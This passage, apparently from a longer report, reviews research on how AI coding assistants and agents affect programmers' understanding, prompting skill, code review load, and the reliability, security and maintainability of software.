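### A new library and an old code base

Programmers also have to learn about code that neither they nor the assistant wrote. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at the same time, to 52 developers who had never used it. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant running on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

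The group that used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The paper gives a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on code-reading questions. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

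Two smaller studies found no clear difference in understanding. In the experiment with the web application, Qiao and colleagues had 15 graduate students add one feature without Copilot and then another with it. With Copilot, they finished the first part of the work in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application after using Copilot and 52% after working without it (p = 0.59).

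This result does not rule out a real loss of understanding, because a sample of 15 can easily miss a moderate difference. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application a little when they started using Copilot, which may have raised their scores in that condition. The questions were also mainly about existing code that no participant had written, so writing a feature by hand gave them less of an advantage than it did in the experiments on people's own code.

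Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, compared 21 people working with and without AI. Oertel and colleagues summarise the study as finding no major difference in comprehension. But participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it, and they struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had learned to new tasks. An average across all participants can hide a large loss for people who work this way.

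### Effort, reading or self-selection

Perhaps less engaged people rely on AI more and would have understood less anyway. This could explain a lot of the variation among AI users, who decided for themselves how to use the tool. It can't explain the main results, because Shen and Tamkin assigned people to groups at random, as did Balepur and colleagues, and Oertel and colleagues compared each participant's performance across conditions.

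That variation was large in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. From screen recordings, they sorted most of the AI group into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
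| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about the same as the group without AI, probably because they did most of the same work. Only five people had the assistant write code and still scored well, which is too few to show that asking for explanations protects learning. Anthropic also says the patterns don't establish cause.

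Balepur and colleagues found similar differences among agent users. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions. The six who sometimes accepted changes automatically, by sending their next prompt without reviewing them, averaged 62%. Students who translated the requirements into technical terms in their prompts averaged 74%, compared with 65% for those who copied the wording of the task. The students who reviewed each file also had stronger backgrounds, but adjusting for background didn't remove the pattern. The groups are small, and they overlap because a student could use several styles.

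Oertel and colleagues measured reliance by the share of the final code that came from the assistant and the share of the task description that participants copied into their prompts. Participants who scored higher on either measure tended to find errors more slowly, and those who scored high on both were slower still. This analysis was exploratory, and it can't separate the effect of relying on the assistant from the habits of people who rely on it.

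Reading less doesn't seem to fully explain poor comprehension. In Qiao and colleagues' experiment, students with low comprehension scores spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 8% for those with high scores. The high scorers looked at the code in the project straight after adding to it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 for the low scorers. They may have learned more because they were checking how the new code fitted the rest, or students who already understood the project may have found such checks easier.

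The effort of producing code is a more convincing explanation, though typing is not the part that matters. People in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who retyped the assistant's code scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. Solving problems may matter more, since the median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and many of the errors made without AI involved concepts the quiz covered. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study thought that the mistakes they made while writing code had shown them where to look for planted errors.

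Time spent on the task is hard to separate from effort. The participants who looked for planted errors had spent ten minutes longer on their self-written solution, and the extra time alone might have helped them find the errors. Time is unlikely to explain the difference in knowledge of Trio, though, because both groups spent about equally long on the tasks.

### Whether programmers notice the gap

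Storey warns that people who accept an AI's answers with little scrutiny also become more confident, which would make cognitive debt hard to detect. The experiments suggest that programmers have at least a rough idea of what they don't understand. Of the 33 people who rated their understanding in Oertel and colleagues' study, 12 gave a higher rating for code they wrote themselves, 3 gave a higher rating for generated code, and 18 rated both the same. People who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students who rated their understanding higher also tended to score higher.

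These people had been asked to think about their understanding, which rarely happens at work. Knowing about the gap also didn't necessarily make programmers want to close it. Agent users recognised that they understood their code less well than they might have, but still preferred the agent to the chatbot. One rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". In the error-finding experiment, ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one of them said, "That's a problem for my future self."

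### Other people's code and explanations on demand

Programmers have always maintained code that other people wrote, so it may seem odd to worry about code from an assistant. Storey agrees that incomplete understanding is nothing new and that no one person has to understand a whole system, as long as the team together understands enough to change it safely. The comparison with unseen code also supports this view, since a programmer who prompted for a feature and got it working knows more about it than one who inherits it.

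But a colleague who writes code also builds a theory of it. If an agent writes the code and nobody studies it, the whole team may lack one. This could happen with several features at once, because agents produce code faster than people can learn it.

The programmer can ask the assistant to explain the code, which should work well for facts that are in the code. An agent could open the order-entry code and find out whether new orders start with a discount of 0, but it can't find out why reprints have to match the originals unless someone has written down the reason. Storey calls missing records of goals and reasons intent debt, and warns against letting AI write all the documentation, because a team can then appear to understand its system when nobody does.

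People also have to ask for explanations and take them in, and the evidence that this helps is mixed. The five people who had the assistant write code and still did well on the Trio quiz had all asked it to explain things. But the six students who asked Balepur and colleagues' agent to explain the project averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, about the same as those who copied the task into their prompts. Ten of the 15 participants in Qiao and colleagues' experiment said that Copilot hadn't helped them understand the application. Some found that its explanations covered only the lines it was changing.

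None of these results settles whether explanations on demand can make up for weaker understanding. For the error search, the Trio quiz and the website extension, the researchers removed the agent or assistant before measuring anything. The results show what people know unaided, which matters when they judge an agent's work or have to manage without it, but not how much harder maintenance becomes when a current agent can answer questions. A fairer test would compare people who wrote a program with people who prompted for one, measuring the time they take and the faults they introduce when they use an agent to change it months later.

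The experiments also tested individuals on small programs within a single session, so they provide little evidence about the shared, gradual loss that Storey describes. Logs from coding tools cover far more people over longer periods. But as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues, these logs record people using the abilities they have, and are much less useful for finding out whether people are gaining new ones.

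## How programmers learn these skills

Prompting well could be a separate skill, or it could mostly be ordinary programming knowledge put into English. Programmers could learn a separate skill in a short course or by using an assistant a lot. But if prompting depends on programming knowledge, beginners will have to learn a good deal of programming first, even if they never plan to write much code.

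### Programming knowledge, writing and reasoning

In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) tested 100 university students in Zurich who had all taken an introductory computer science course and used language models for programming. The students completed three small web programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4 on a platform that hid the code, so nobody gained an advantage by reading or editing it.

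The students had to recreate or extend working applications, including a meal planner and a toy program whose labels gave no clue to its purpose. They explored the applications themselves because they could have pasted written descriptions into a prompt. A grader scored each feature without knowing whose work it was. The students also took tests of computer science and reasoning and wrote an essay explaining a technical concept to a non-expert.

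| Measure | Correlation with vibe coding score | After adjusting for reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science test | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Reasoning test | 0.35 | |
| Essay | 0.29 | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Quality of the prompts, as rated by an expert | 0.48 | |

Computer science and writing scores together explained about 21% of the variation in results. Computer science added 12.5 percentage points to what writing alone explained, and writing added 5.9 points to what computer science alone explained. Most of the variation must have other causes, including chance.

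Programming knowledge seems to help even when people never see the code. Thorgeirsson and colleagues suggest that computer science students may learn to divide problems into parts and describe a program's behaviour, or may know more useful terms. They didn't test these explanations. The reasoning test was also short and not very reliable, so adjusting for it may have removed only part of the effect of general ability.

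Writing skill probably matters because it improves prompts. Students who wrote better essays also wrote better prompts, and students with better prompts built better applications. Once the researchers accounted for prompt quality, the link between essay quality and results was no longer significant. They found no sign that writing mattered most for the toy program, though they had expected this because the model couldn't infer the program's purpose.

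These correlations make it unlikely that prompting is a completely separate skill, but they don't show that a course in writing or computer science would make someone better at vibe coding.

### What experienced developers do differently

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that used Cursor. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an issue of the Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter about the study, reports that developers with 6.6 more years of experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. If an average developer accepted half of the agent's code, the more experienced one would accept about 53%.

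The more experienced developers were also 1.6 percentage points more likely to send a planning message before asking for code, and 0.8 points less likely to ask the agent to explain code. People who planned first also had higher acceptance rates. According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Sarkar thinks agents may shift programming from typing to "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents".

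The differences are small, and acceptance is a rough measure of skill. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, which probably doesn't mean they were better at judging it. Experienced developers may describe tasks more clearly or choose tasks that suit the agent better. The pattern remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, seniority and industry, but this doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

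Sarkar also compared 24 organisations that had access to the agent with 8 that didn't. Those with access merged 39% more code changes per week after the agent became the default, with no significant change in how often they reverted them. Because the comparison was between whole organisations, it doesn't show which developers gained most.

Line completion seems to help less experienced developers more. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership notes that they accepted its suggestions more often than experienced developers did. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that access to a completion tool raised the number of tasks developers completed by 26%. Less experienced developers used the tool more and gained more from it. A completion tool helps with the next few lines of a task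 already started, whereas an agent needs a description of the whole task. This difference would explain why experience matters more with agents, though nobody has tested this directly.

Knowing a particular project may matter, in addition to general experience. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 agent pull requests, up to August 2025, from 1,391 open-source projects. The projects accepted 6,819 of them. The researchers called developers "core" if they were roughly in the top fifth by share of a project's pull requests written or reviewed, and "peripheral" otherwise.

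| | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Work they gave to agents | Mostly documentation and tests | An even mix of bug fixes, features, documentation and tests |
| Comments in review | Slightly more, often proposing a different solution | Slightly fewer, often about how the code was organised |
| Automated checks | More consistent about requiring a pass before merging | More likely to merge without running any |

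On average, developers made no changes to 74.1% of the accepted pull requests, and only 22% had review comments. So even core developers usually left the agent's code unchanged.

Core and peripheral developers differ in responsibility as well as skill. Core developers often maintain the project's main version, and may run automated checks because the project requires it. Some peripheral developers may work on projects that have no automated checks. An expert programmer who joined a project a month earlier would also count as peripheral. The results are therefore better evidence of how developers' roles affect their use of agents than of how skill affects it.

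### Beginners' mistakes

Beginners often hand over a whole assignment before trying it themselves. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Ericson and colleagues, 2023) studied 33 learners aged 10 to 17 who used OpenAI's early Codex model while learning Python. Of the 1,666 prompts they sent, 46% came at the start of a task, nearly always before the learner had written any code. They often copied the full task description.

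Each task had a second part, in which learners had to change the program without Codex. Those who had asked for the whole solution in one prompt scored highest on the first part and lowest on the second. Learners chose how to work, so those who found the tasks hard may have been more likely to ask for everything at once.

In *Student-AI Interaction*, Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues (2024) saw similar behaviour in 15 introductory programming students using GPT-3.5. In about a third of cases, the student submitted the full task description without first trying the task. Few students checked their solutions, and only 65% of the solutions were correct.

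Copying an assignment into a prompt can work when a teacher has already described the problem precisely, but the wholesaler's programmer has only the owner's sentence about discounts. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had students take the harder step of describing the problem themselves. They showed students example inputs and outputs and asked them to write the prompt. According to Amoozadeh and colleagues' summary of the study, students had trouble expressing their understanding of the problem and using the right programming terms. Thorgeirsson and colleagues add that students who had gone beyond an introductory course did better.

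Learning more terms may not be enough to write better prompts. In a later study of beginners' prompts, which Thorgeirsson and colleagues also review, Lucchetti and colleagues (2025) found that replacing imprecise words with more precise ones had little effect on the code, but using a word with a different meaning, such as "print" instead of "return", did matter. The information in a prompt predicted success better than its technical vocabulary did. Students who were stuck often reworded a prompt without adding information, which rarely helped.

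Suppose the wholesaler's program wrongly gives a discount on an order of exactly €500. The prompt "The discount is still wrong, please calculate it properly" gives the assistant no new information. A more useful prompt is "An order of exactly €500 should stay at €500", which specifies the change without technical terms. To write it, the programmer has to find the case that fails, which takes some of the same thinking as debugging.

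In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025), Geng, Shah and colleagues compared students on introductory and advanced courses. The advanced students' prompts were much more likely to include relevant details about the application's features and code. Beginners may leave these out because they don't know which details affect the result.

Researchers observed many of these mistakes in studies of old models. A current agent may produce a working program from a poor prompt if it can find or guess the missing details.

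### Practice and colleagues

Frequent use of AI doesn't reliably make people better at instructing it. In Thorgeirsson and colleagues' study, students who used language models more often did worse at vibe coding (a correlation of −0.26). They were no better or worse at computer science, but they also wrote weaker essays. The researchers suggest that heavy use may harm writing, or that weaker writers may turn to AI more. Judging by the paper's reported figures, adjusting for writing skill would reduce the correlation to about −0.19, so writing skill explains only part of it. The students rated their own overall use of language models, and that use may have had little to do with programming.

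*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) is more optimistic about practice. It compares how often projects merged agents' pull requests from quarter to quarter, and attributes the pattern to teams getting better at writing prompts and reviewing code. But the agents also improved over this period, so the change in merge rates doesn't show how much people learned.

Heavy users also find more of a tool's features. Cursor reports that in June 2026, 81% of its heaviest users used sub-agents, compared with 15% of typical users. The gap could reflect bigger tasks as well as greater skill. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents can make agents worse at small tasks, so using them everywhere would be a bad habit.

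People often start using a tool because their colleagues do. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026, after the company made two coding agents available in the terminal. The researchers looked at who tried one of them, Copilot CLI, and who then used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

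| Compared with engineers who had no such colleagues, or had not used Copilot in their editor | Odds of trying it | Odds of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager used it | +216% | +66% |
| The engineer's own manager used it | +82% | +22% |
| The engineer had used Copilot in the editor on 60 or more days | +83% | Lower, by 12% to 15% |

When few people try the tool in any one week, a 216% increase in the odds raises an engineer's chance of trying it by only a few percentage points, for example from 2% to about 6%. The researchers adjusted for division, seniority and how much code people wrote, but engineers in the same part of a company also do similar work and hear the same announcements, so colleagues' influence may not explain all of the increase.

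People who had used Copilot in their editor were quicker to try the new agent but slightly less likely to keep using it, perhaps because they already had a tool that suited them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that engineers who adopted either agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. None of this measures how well people prompted or checked code. Someone who starts using an agent because a colleague does may pick up both good and bad methods from that colleague.

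### Teaching people to prompt

Training could teach programmers some of what they don't learn through practice. Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026, *Prompt Coach*) built a tutor that works inside the code editor. It rates a prompt on eight qualities and asks questions about the weak ones, but doesn't rewrite the prompt. For instance, if the prompt doesn't mention empty inputs, the tutor may ask what the function should do with an empty list.

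Fifteen professional developers, all of whom already used AI assistants at work, wrote prompts for three programming problems. They then spent an hour improving these prompts with the tutor, and afterwards wrote prompts for three new problems without it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the prompts from 0 to 100:

| Quality | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Constraints | 50.5 | 66.5 |
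| Error handling | 52.6 | 68.7 |
| Context | 56.6 | 69.9 |
| Clarity | 79.9 | 79.7 |

The developers already wrote clearly, and improved most at including details they had been leaving out. Participants in Eibl and colleagues' study also often left out constraints and error handling, so the tutor at least seems to address the right omissions.

The study had no control group, so the second set of problems may have led the developers to write more detailed prompts, or they may have improved through practice. GPT-4.1 both guided the developers and rated their prompts, so they may have learned to write prompts that this model rates highly. They also wrote the second set of prompts soon after the training, so the study doesn't show how much they would remember a month later.

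Mehra and colleagues' research questions covered prompt quality and developers' opinions of the tutor, not whether the code improved. Thorgeirsson and colleagues' correlation of 0.48 between prompt quality and results suggests that better prompts help, but they used different criteria and a human expert. Eibl and colleagues found almost no link between the detail in a prompt and people's satisfaction with the code. Mehra and colleagues took their problems from APPS, a benchmark with test cases, so a follow-up study could generate code from the prompts written before and after training and compare how many tests each set passes.

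Some teachers emphasize dividing up the problem more than wording the prompt. Leo Porter and Daniel Zingaro, who also worked on the comparison of introductory and advanced students, wrote the textbook *Learn AI-Assisted Python Programming*. It teaches beginners to break a program into functions small enough for an assistant to write, and to read and test the results. Experienced users of agents do something similar, but there is little evidence on whether this approach teaches students better than a traditional course does. A fair comparison would give students from both kinds of course the same unfamiliar project and the same agent, then assess the finished programs and how well the students understood them.

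Results from classes that use current agents are still preliminary. Researchers at Brown University analysing a course that used Claude in the summer of 2026 report that most students set their own limits on when and how much to use agents. A majority worried about not understanding their code, and most worried that students would learn less if introductory courses used agents this way. These opinions don't measure how much the students learned.

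### Whether people can learn to supervise without writing code

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) says that current agents need a skilled person who understands both the subject and what the agent can do. If people gain that understanding mainly by writing code, agents could reduce the number of people able to supervise them. In Brookings' *Borrowed expertise*, Niam Yaraghi makes this argument about work in general, saying that companies benefit from AI partly because they employ senior experts, but that AI also removes the conditions in which junior staff would become experts.

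Some teachers draw a similar conclusion about education. In *Why the Computer Science Curriculum Shouldn't Include Vibe Coding*, Mawhorter (2025) bases this position mainly on years of teaching undergraduate labs rather than on new research.

The opposing view is that people can build the same expertise by planning, testing and correcting an assistant's work. An earlier experiment with the learners aged 10 to 17 gives this some support. Those who had used Codex did no worse a week later, when nobody could use it, than those who hadn't. Among learners who had started with better scores in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners, those who had used Codex remembered more.

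But the course gave the children regular practice without AI, because they had to change each program by hand after writing it. They also got feedback from instructors. The experiment therefore supports mixing assisted and unassisted work, but it doesn't show what happens to people who only prompt. The benefit for better-prepared learners also suggests that assistants could widen the gap between students.

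Later results suggest that how people use the assistant matters. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who asked it only about concepts learned much more than those who had it write all the code. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, vibe coders who coded more without AI also checked generated code more often, but this may be because careful people prefer to do more themselves.

The advantage of experienced developers can't settle the dispute. Nearly all of them learned to program before agents existed, so no comparable group gained the same years of experience by supervising agents. They also spent those years dealing with customers, failed projects and old code. Someone can learn why the wholesaler's reprints must match the originals without writing the code that prints them. But writing or debugging code is a more likely way to learn that Python's `or` treats a saved discount of 0 as missing.

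Courses could therefore have students practise the parts of programming that supervising AI requires, such as predicting how a program will behave, finding errors that a teacher has planted in generated code, or repairing by hand a feature that an agent has written. No one knows whether this would produce people as capable as today's experienced developers, and finding out would take years because expertise develops slowly.

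### Habits that expire

Some of what people learn about assistants soon goes out of date. In a 2022 study by Jiang and colleagues, people treated prompts as a new programming notation with a makeshift syntax. Thorgeirsson and colleagues, who cite the study, say it isn't clear whether this still holds. The best size for a delegated task also grows as agents become more reliable, so someone who learned to delegate with a weaker agent may now be dividing work too finely.

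A change of tool can have the same effect. Shortly after the period that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, Microsoft announced that most of its engineers would lose their Claude Code licences and should move to Copilot CLI. Engineers could still use what they knew about describing and checking code changes, but had to learn new commands and settings.

Developers take a while to adjust to better models. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a study by Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar of 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. When better models arrived, developers first gave AI more of the same kinds of work, then began giving it harder tasks after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, messages about complex tasks rose by 68% and those about simple tasks by 22%.

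The study suggests that developers needed time to discover what the new models could do, and that companies had to change how they worked. Harder tasks may also have come up for other reasons, and Cursor profits when people use its product more. Messages about learning rose by 50%, slightly more than the 44% increase in messages per user, so developers were asking for more help with learning as well as for more code. The figures don't show how much they learned from the answers.

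## Effects on software reliability

Developers who give AI more and harder work can ship more code, but users mostly care whether the program does what it should. Reliability is how consistently it does that in normal use. Security is how well it resists attack, and maintainability, as the ISO 25010 standard defines it, is how effectively and efficiently people can modify it.

In the wholesaler's program, a wrong invoice total is a reliability problem, and a web page that shows one customer another customer's prices is a security problem. A discount rule copied into four files is a maintainability problem. Every invoice may be right today, but whoever changes the rule next year may miss a copy, and then some invoices will be wrong.

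### How many defects reach users

A defect reaches users if somebody introduces it and nobody catches it in testing or review. Over a given period:

```
defects reaching users = changes × defects per change × share missed in checking
```

Suppose a team makes 100 changes with an average of 0.2 defects each and misses 30% of the defects when checking, so six reach users. AI then helps the team make 200 changes with the same average number of defects. Reviewers have twice as much to read and now miss 40% of the defects, so 16 reach users. To keep that number at six, the team could miss only 15%, half the original rate.

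These invented numbers illustrate why a team can feel that quality has barely changed. Escaped defects per change rise by only a third, from 0.06 to 0.08, but the total number of defects users encounter almost triples. Users may still prefer the second situation if the extra changes are worth having. The formula also counts every defect equally, whether it misplaces a label or charges customers the wrong amount.

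### Defects in generated code

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest overview of these bugs. Its updated version covers 126 peer-reviewed studies up to June 2026. Functional bugs, where the code does the wrong thing, appeared in 83% of the studies, stability bugs in 59% and syntax bugs in 48%.

These percentages show how many studies reported each kind of problem, not how often it occurred. A study that found one syntax error in a thousand programs counts the same as one that found an error in every second program. "Stability" also covers crashes, slow code and, most commonly, code that is merely hard to maintain. Most of these bugs occur in handwritten code too, though calls to functions or libraries that don't exist are more typical of AI. About 85% of the studies examined OpenAI's GPT models, and only three examined Cursor, so the survey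 provides little evidence about current agents.

Few syntax errors reach users, because a compiler or a first run usually exposes them. Code that runs but does the wrong thing is harder to catch. Gao and colleagues cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found bugs caused by misunderstood requests harder to fix than other bugs.

Researchers compare agents with people by tracking what happens to code after a project merges it. Their results depend on both how many defects each change had and how well it was checked, because they include only defects that reviewers missed and somebody found later.

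Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed about 26,000 merged pull requests for 90 days to see how often developers reverted (undid) them. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Author of the pull request | Pull requests followed | Reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
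| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differ significantly from people. Even those differences may come from the work rather than the agent, because developers chose which agent to use and for what. Fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from the projects that supplied the human ones. Kraishan detected reverts from the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request changed most. This method misses faulty changes that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

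Xia and Miller (2026) found a less favourable result for agents in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*. They traced individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 to see which later commit, if any, changed each line. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the lines written by agents and 2.7% of those written by humans. After adjusting for the project and the type of file, they estimate that bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than human lines, with a confidence interval from 6% to 116%.

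Developers changed agents' lines about as often as human lines, with no significant difference overall, but more often to repair something. A bug fix can also alter correct lines near the faulty one, so 4.0% is not the share of lines with defects. Some of the "human" lines probably came from AI tools that left no trace, which would make the real difference larger than the measured one.

The studies may disagree partly because their methods detected different agents. Kraishan counted pull requests, and Codex produced about three quarters of the agents' merged pull requests. Xia and Miller identified agents from the author names and signatures on commits. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) found that counting pull requests misses 79% of the projects whose commits reveal Claude Code, while counting commits misses nearly all projects that use Codex.

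Agents' code may contain somewhat fewer or somewhat more defects than people's, depending on the agent and the work. The table applies a range of defect rates to the earlier example of a team that makes 200 changes.

| Defects per change | Escaped defects if checking misses 30% | If it misses 40% | Share the team can miss and stay at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 8 | 30% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 16 | 15% |
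| 0.3 | 18 | 24 | 10% |

The team can double its output without improving its checking if the agent halves the number of defects per change. If the agent instead raises that number by 50%, the team has to catch nine in ten defects.

### Security flaws

In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more confident that it was secure. This would be a bad combination, since confident programmers have less reason to check their code. But the assistant used an early Codex model, and Kraishan notes that a similar experiment by Sandoval and colleagues partly conflicted with this result. Around the same time, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in roughly 40% of the code Copilot suggested for tasks they chose because security mattered.

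Newer studies have scanned real projects for risky patterns, such as a password written into the code. Kraishan found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so it had more code that could contain a risky pattern. Xia and Miller used a different scanner and found that, per line, agents' code had 1.14 times as many security warnings as human code and 1.51 times as many serious ones.

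Kraishan looked for only eight types of weakness in three programming languages, and both scanners can flag harmless code. Neither study repeats the experiment by Perry and colleagues, because neither asked programmers how secure they thought their code was. Agents now seem to produce vulnerable code much less often than Pearce and colleagues found. However, Pearce and colleagues tested only risky tasks, so part of the drop comes from looking at ordinary work.

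### Review at a company that doubled its output

The best evidence on checking comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company paid for AI tools without limits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers for 28 months, to April 2026.

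The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The number of developers also grew, so the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times what it had been, so each had about twice as much to review.

The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Combining the reported percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

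| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before and commented on more of them, but the number that no person looked at rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers can read carefully and still approve without comment, so this doesn't prove that they became careless. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

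The quality measures did not get worse. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a new feature. These results are mildly reassuring, and may mean that AI reviewers caught many of the problems people no longer looked for.

Although the share of changes that were reverted held steady, He, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the number of reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code. The study had no data on incidents or on faults that customers found. It rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but it could easily have missed a slow decline.

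When developers adopted AI, output rose by 27% for ordinary engineers and by about 40% for more senior ones, but the differences between these groups were not statistically significant. Managers' output rose most, by 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute more. Output rose by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Quality may therefore have stayed stable partly because the increase was concentrated in newer projects, which tend to have fewer hidden dependencies to break.

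Code review may also be getting less thorough for reasons unrelated to agents. Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. The study's difference-in-differences design subtracts the change in the second group from the change in the first, so if reviews shorten by ten words in both groups, the estimated effect of agents is zero.

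Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive both in the projects with agents and in those without. Developers' testing improved slightly on all three measures Awan used, and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer. Awan concludes that the decline in review reflects wider changes in software development.

AI use may itself be one of those wider changes. Khosravani and Mockus found that many AI tools leave no mark on the commits they help with, so developers in the comparison projects could have been using them too. If so, the subtraction would remove part of AI's effect. At the company, by contrast, the growth in output directly increased the load on reviewers, and He, Agarwal and colleagues attribute part of that growth to AI. But the company had no comparison group for its review figures, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

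The improvement in testing is welcome, but more tests don't necessarily catch more defects, especially if they rely on wrong mocks.

### Whether the code becomes harder to change

Code that is hard to change can make a program less reliable later, because each repair or new feature is more likely to break something. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistance makes code harder to change. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

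The people who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as those who inherited code written without AI, and the quality of their code did not differ significantly. Borg and colleagues measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code contains patterns known to make it hard to follow. CodeScene, which employs Borg, developed the score, but the time measurements don't depend on it.

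The experiment took place in late 2024, before agents were common. Each person extended the code only once, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when AI-written changes build on each other for months.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked at that longer period. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It used a difference-in-differences design to estimate Cursor's effects.

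| Measure | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% on average, but only in the first two months |
| Commits per month | No clear change on average |
| Warnings from an automated code checker | +30% |
| Complexity of the code | +42% |
| Duplicated code | No clear change |

The extra speed faded after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. (The paper's discussion section gives 25% for complexity, which doesn't match its results.) Warnings and complexity both rise as a program grows. When He, Miller and colleagues modelled growth and quality together in a second analysis, they found no separate effect of Cursor on warnings and an increase of only about 9% in complexity. Most of the problem seems to be that teams had more code to maintain, though the code was also somewhat more complex than its size would suggest.

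Complexity may then have slowed the projects down. The same analysis suggests that doubling a project's complexity cuts the number of lines added the following month by nearly two thirds. But complexity would have to triple to cancel Cursor's boost to speed, so it can't be the only reason the boost faded. Some developers probably stopped using the tool.

These results are compatible with the experiment's. One AI-assisted feature can be easy to extend even if months of such features make a program harder to work on, much as agents' code in SlopCodeBench got worse each time they extended it. Neither study measured defects that reached users. A code checker also couldn't detect cognitive debt, which can slow a team down even when its code is tidy.

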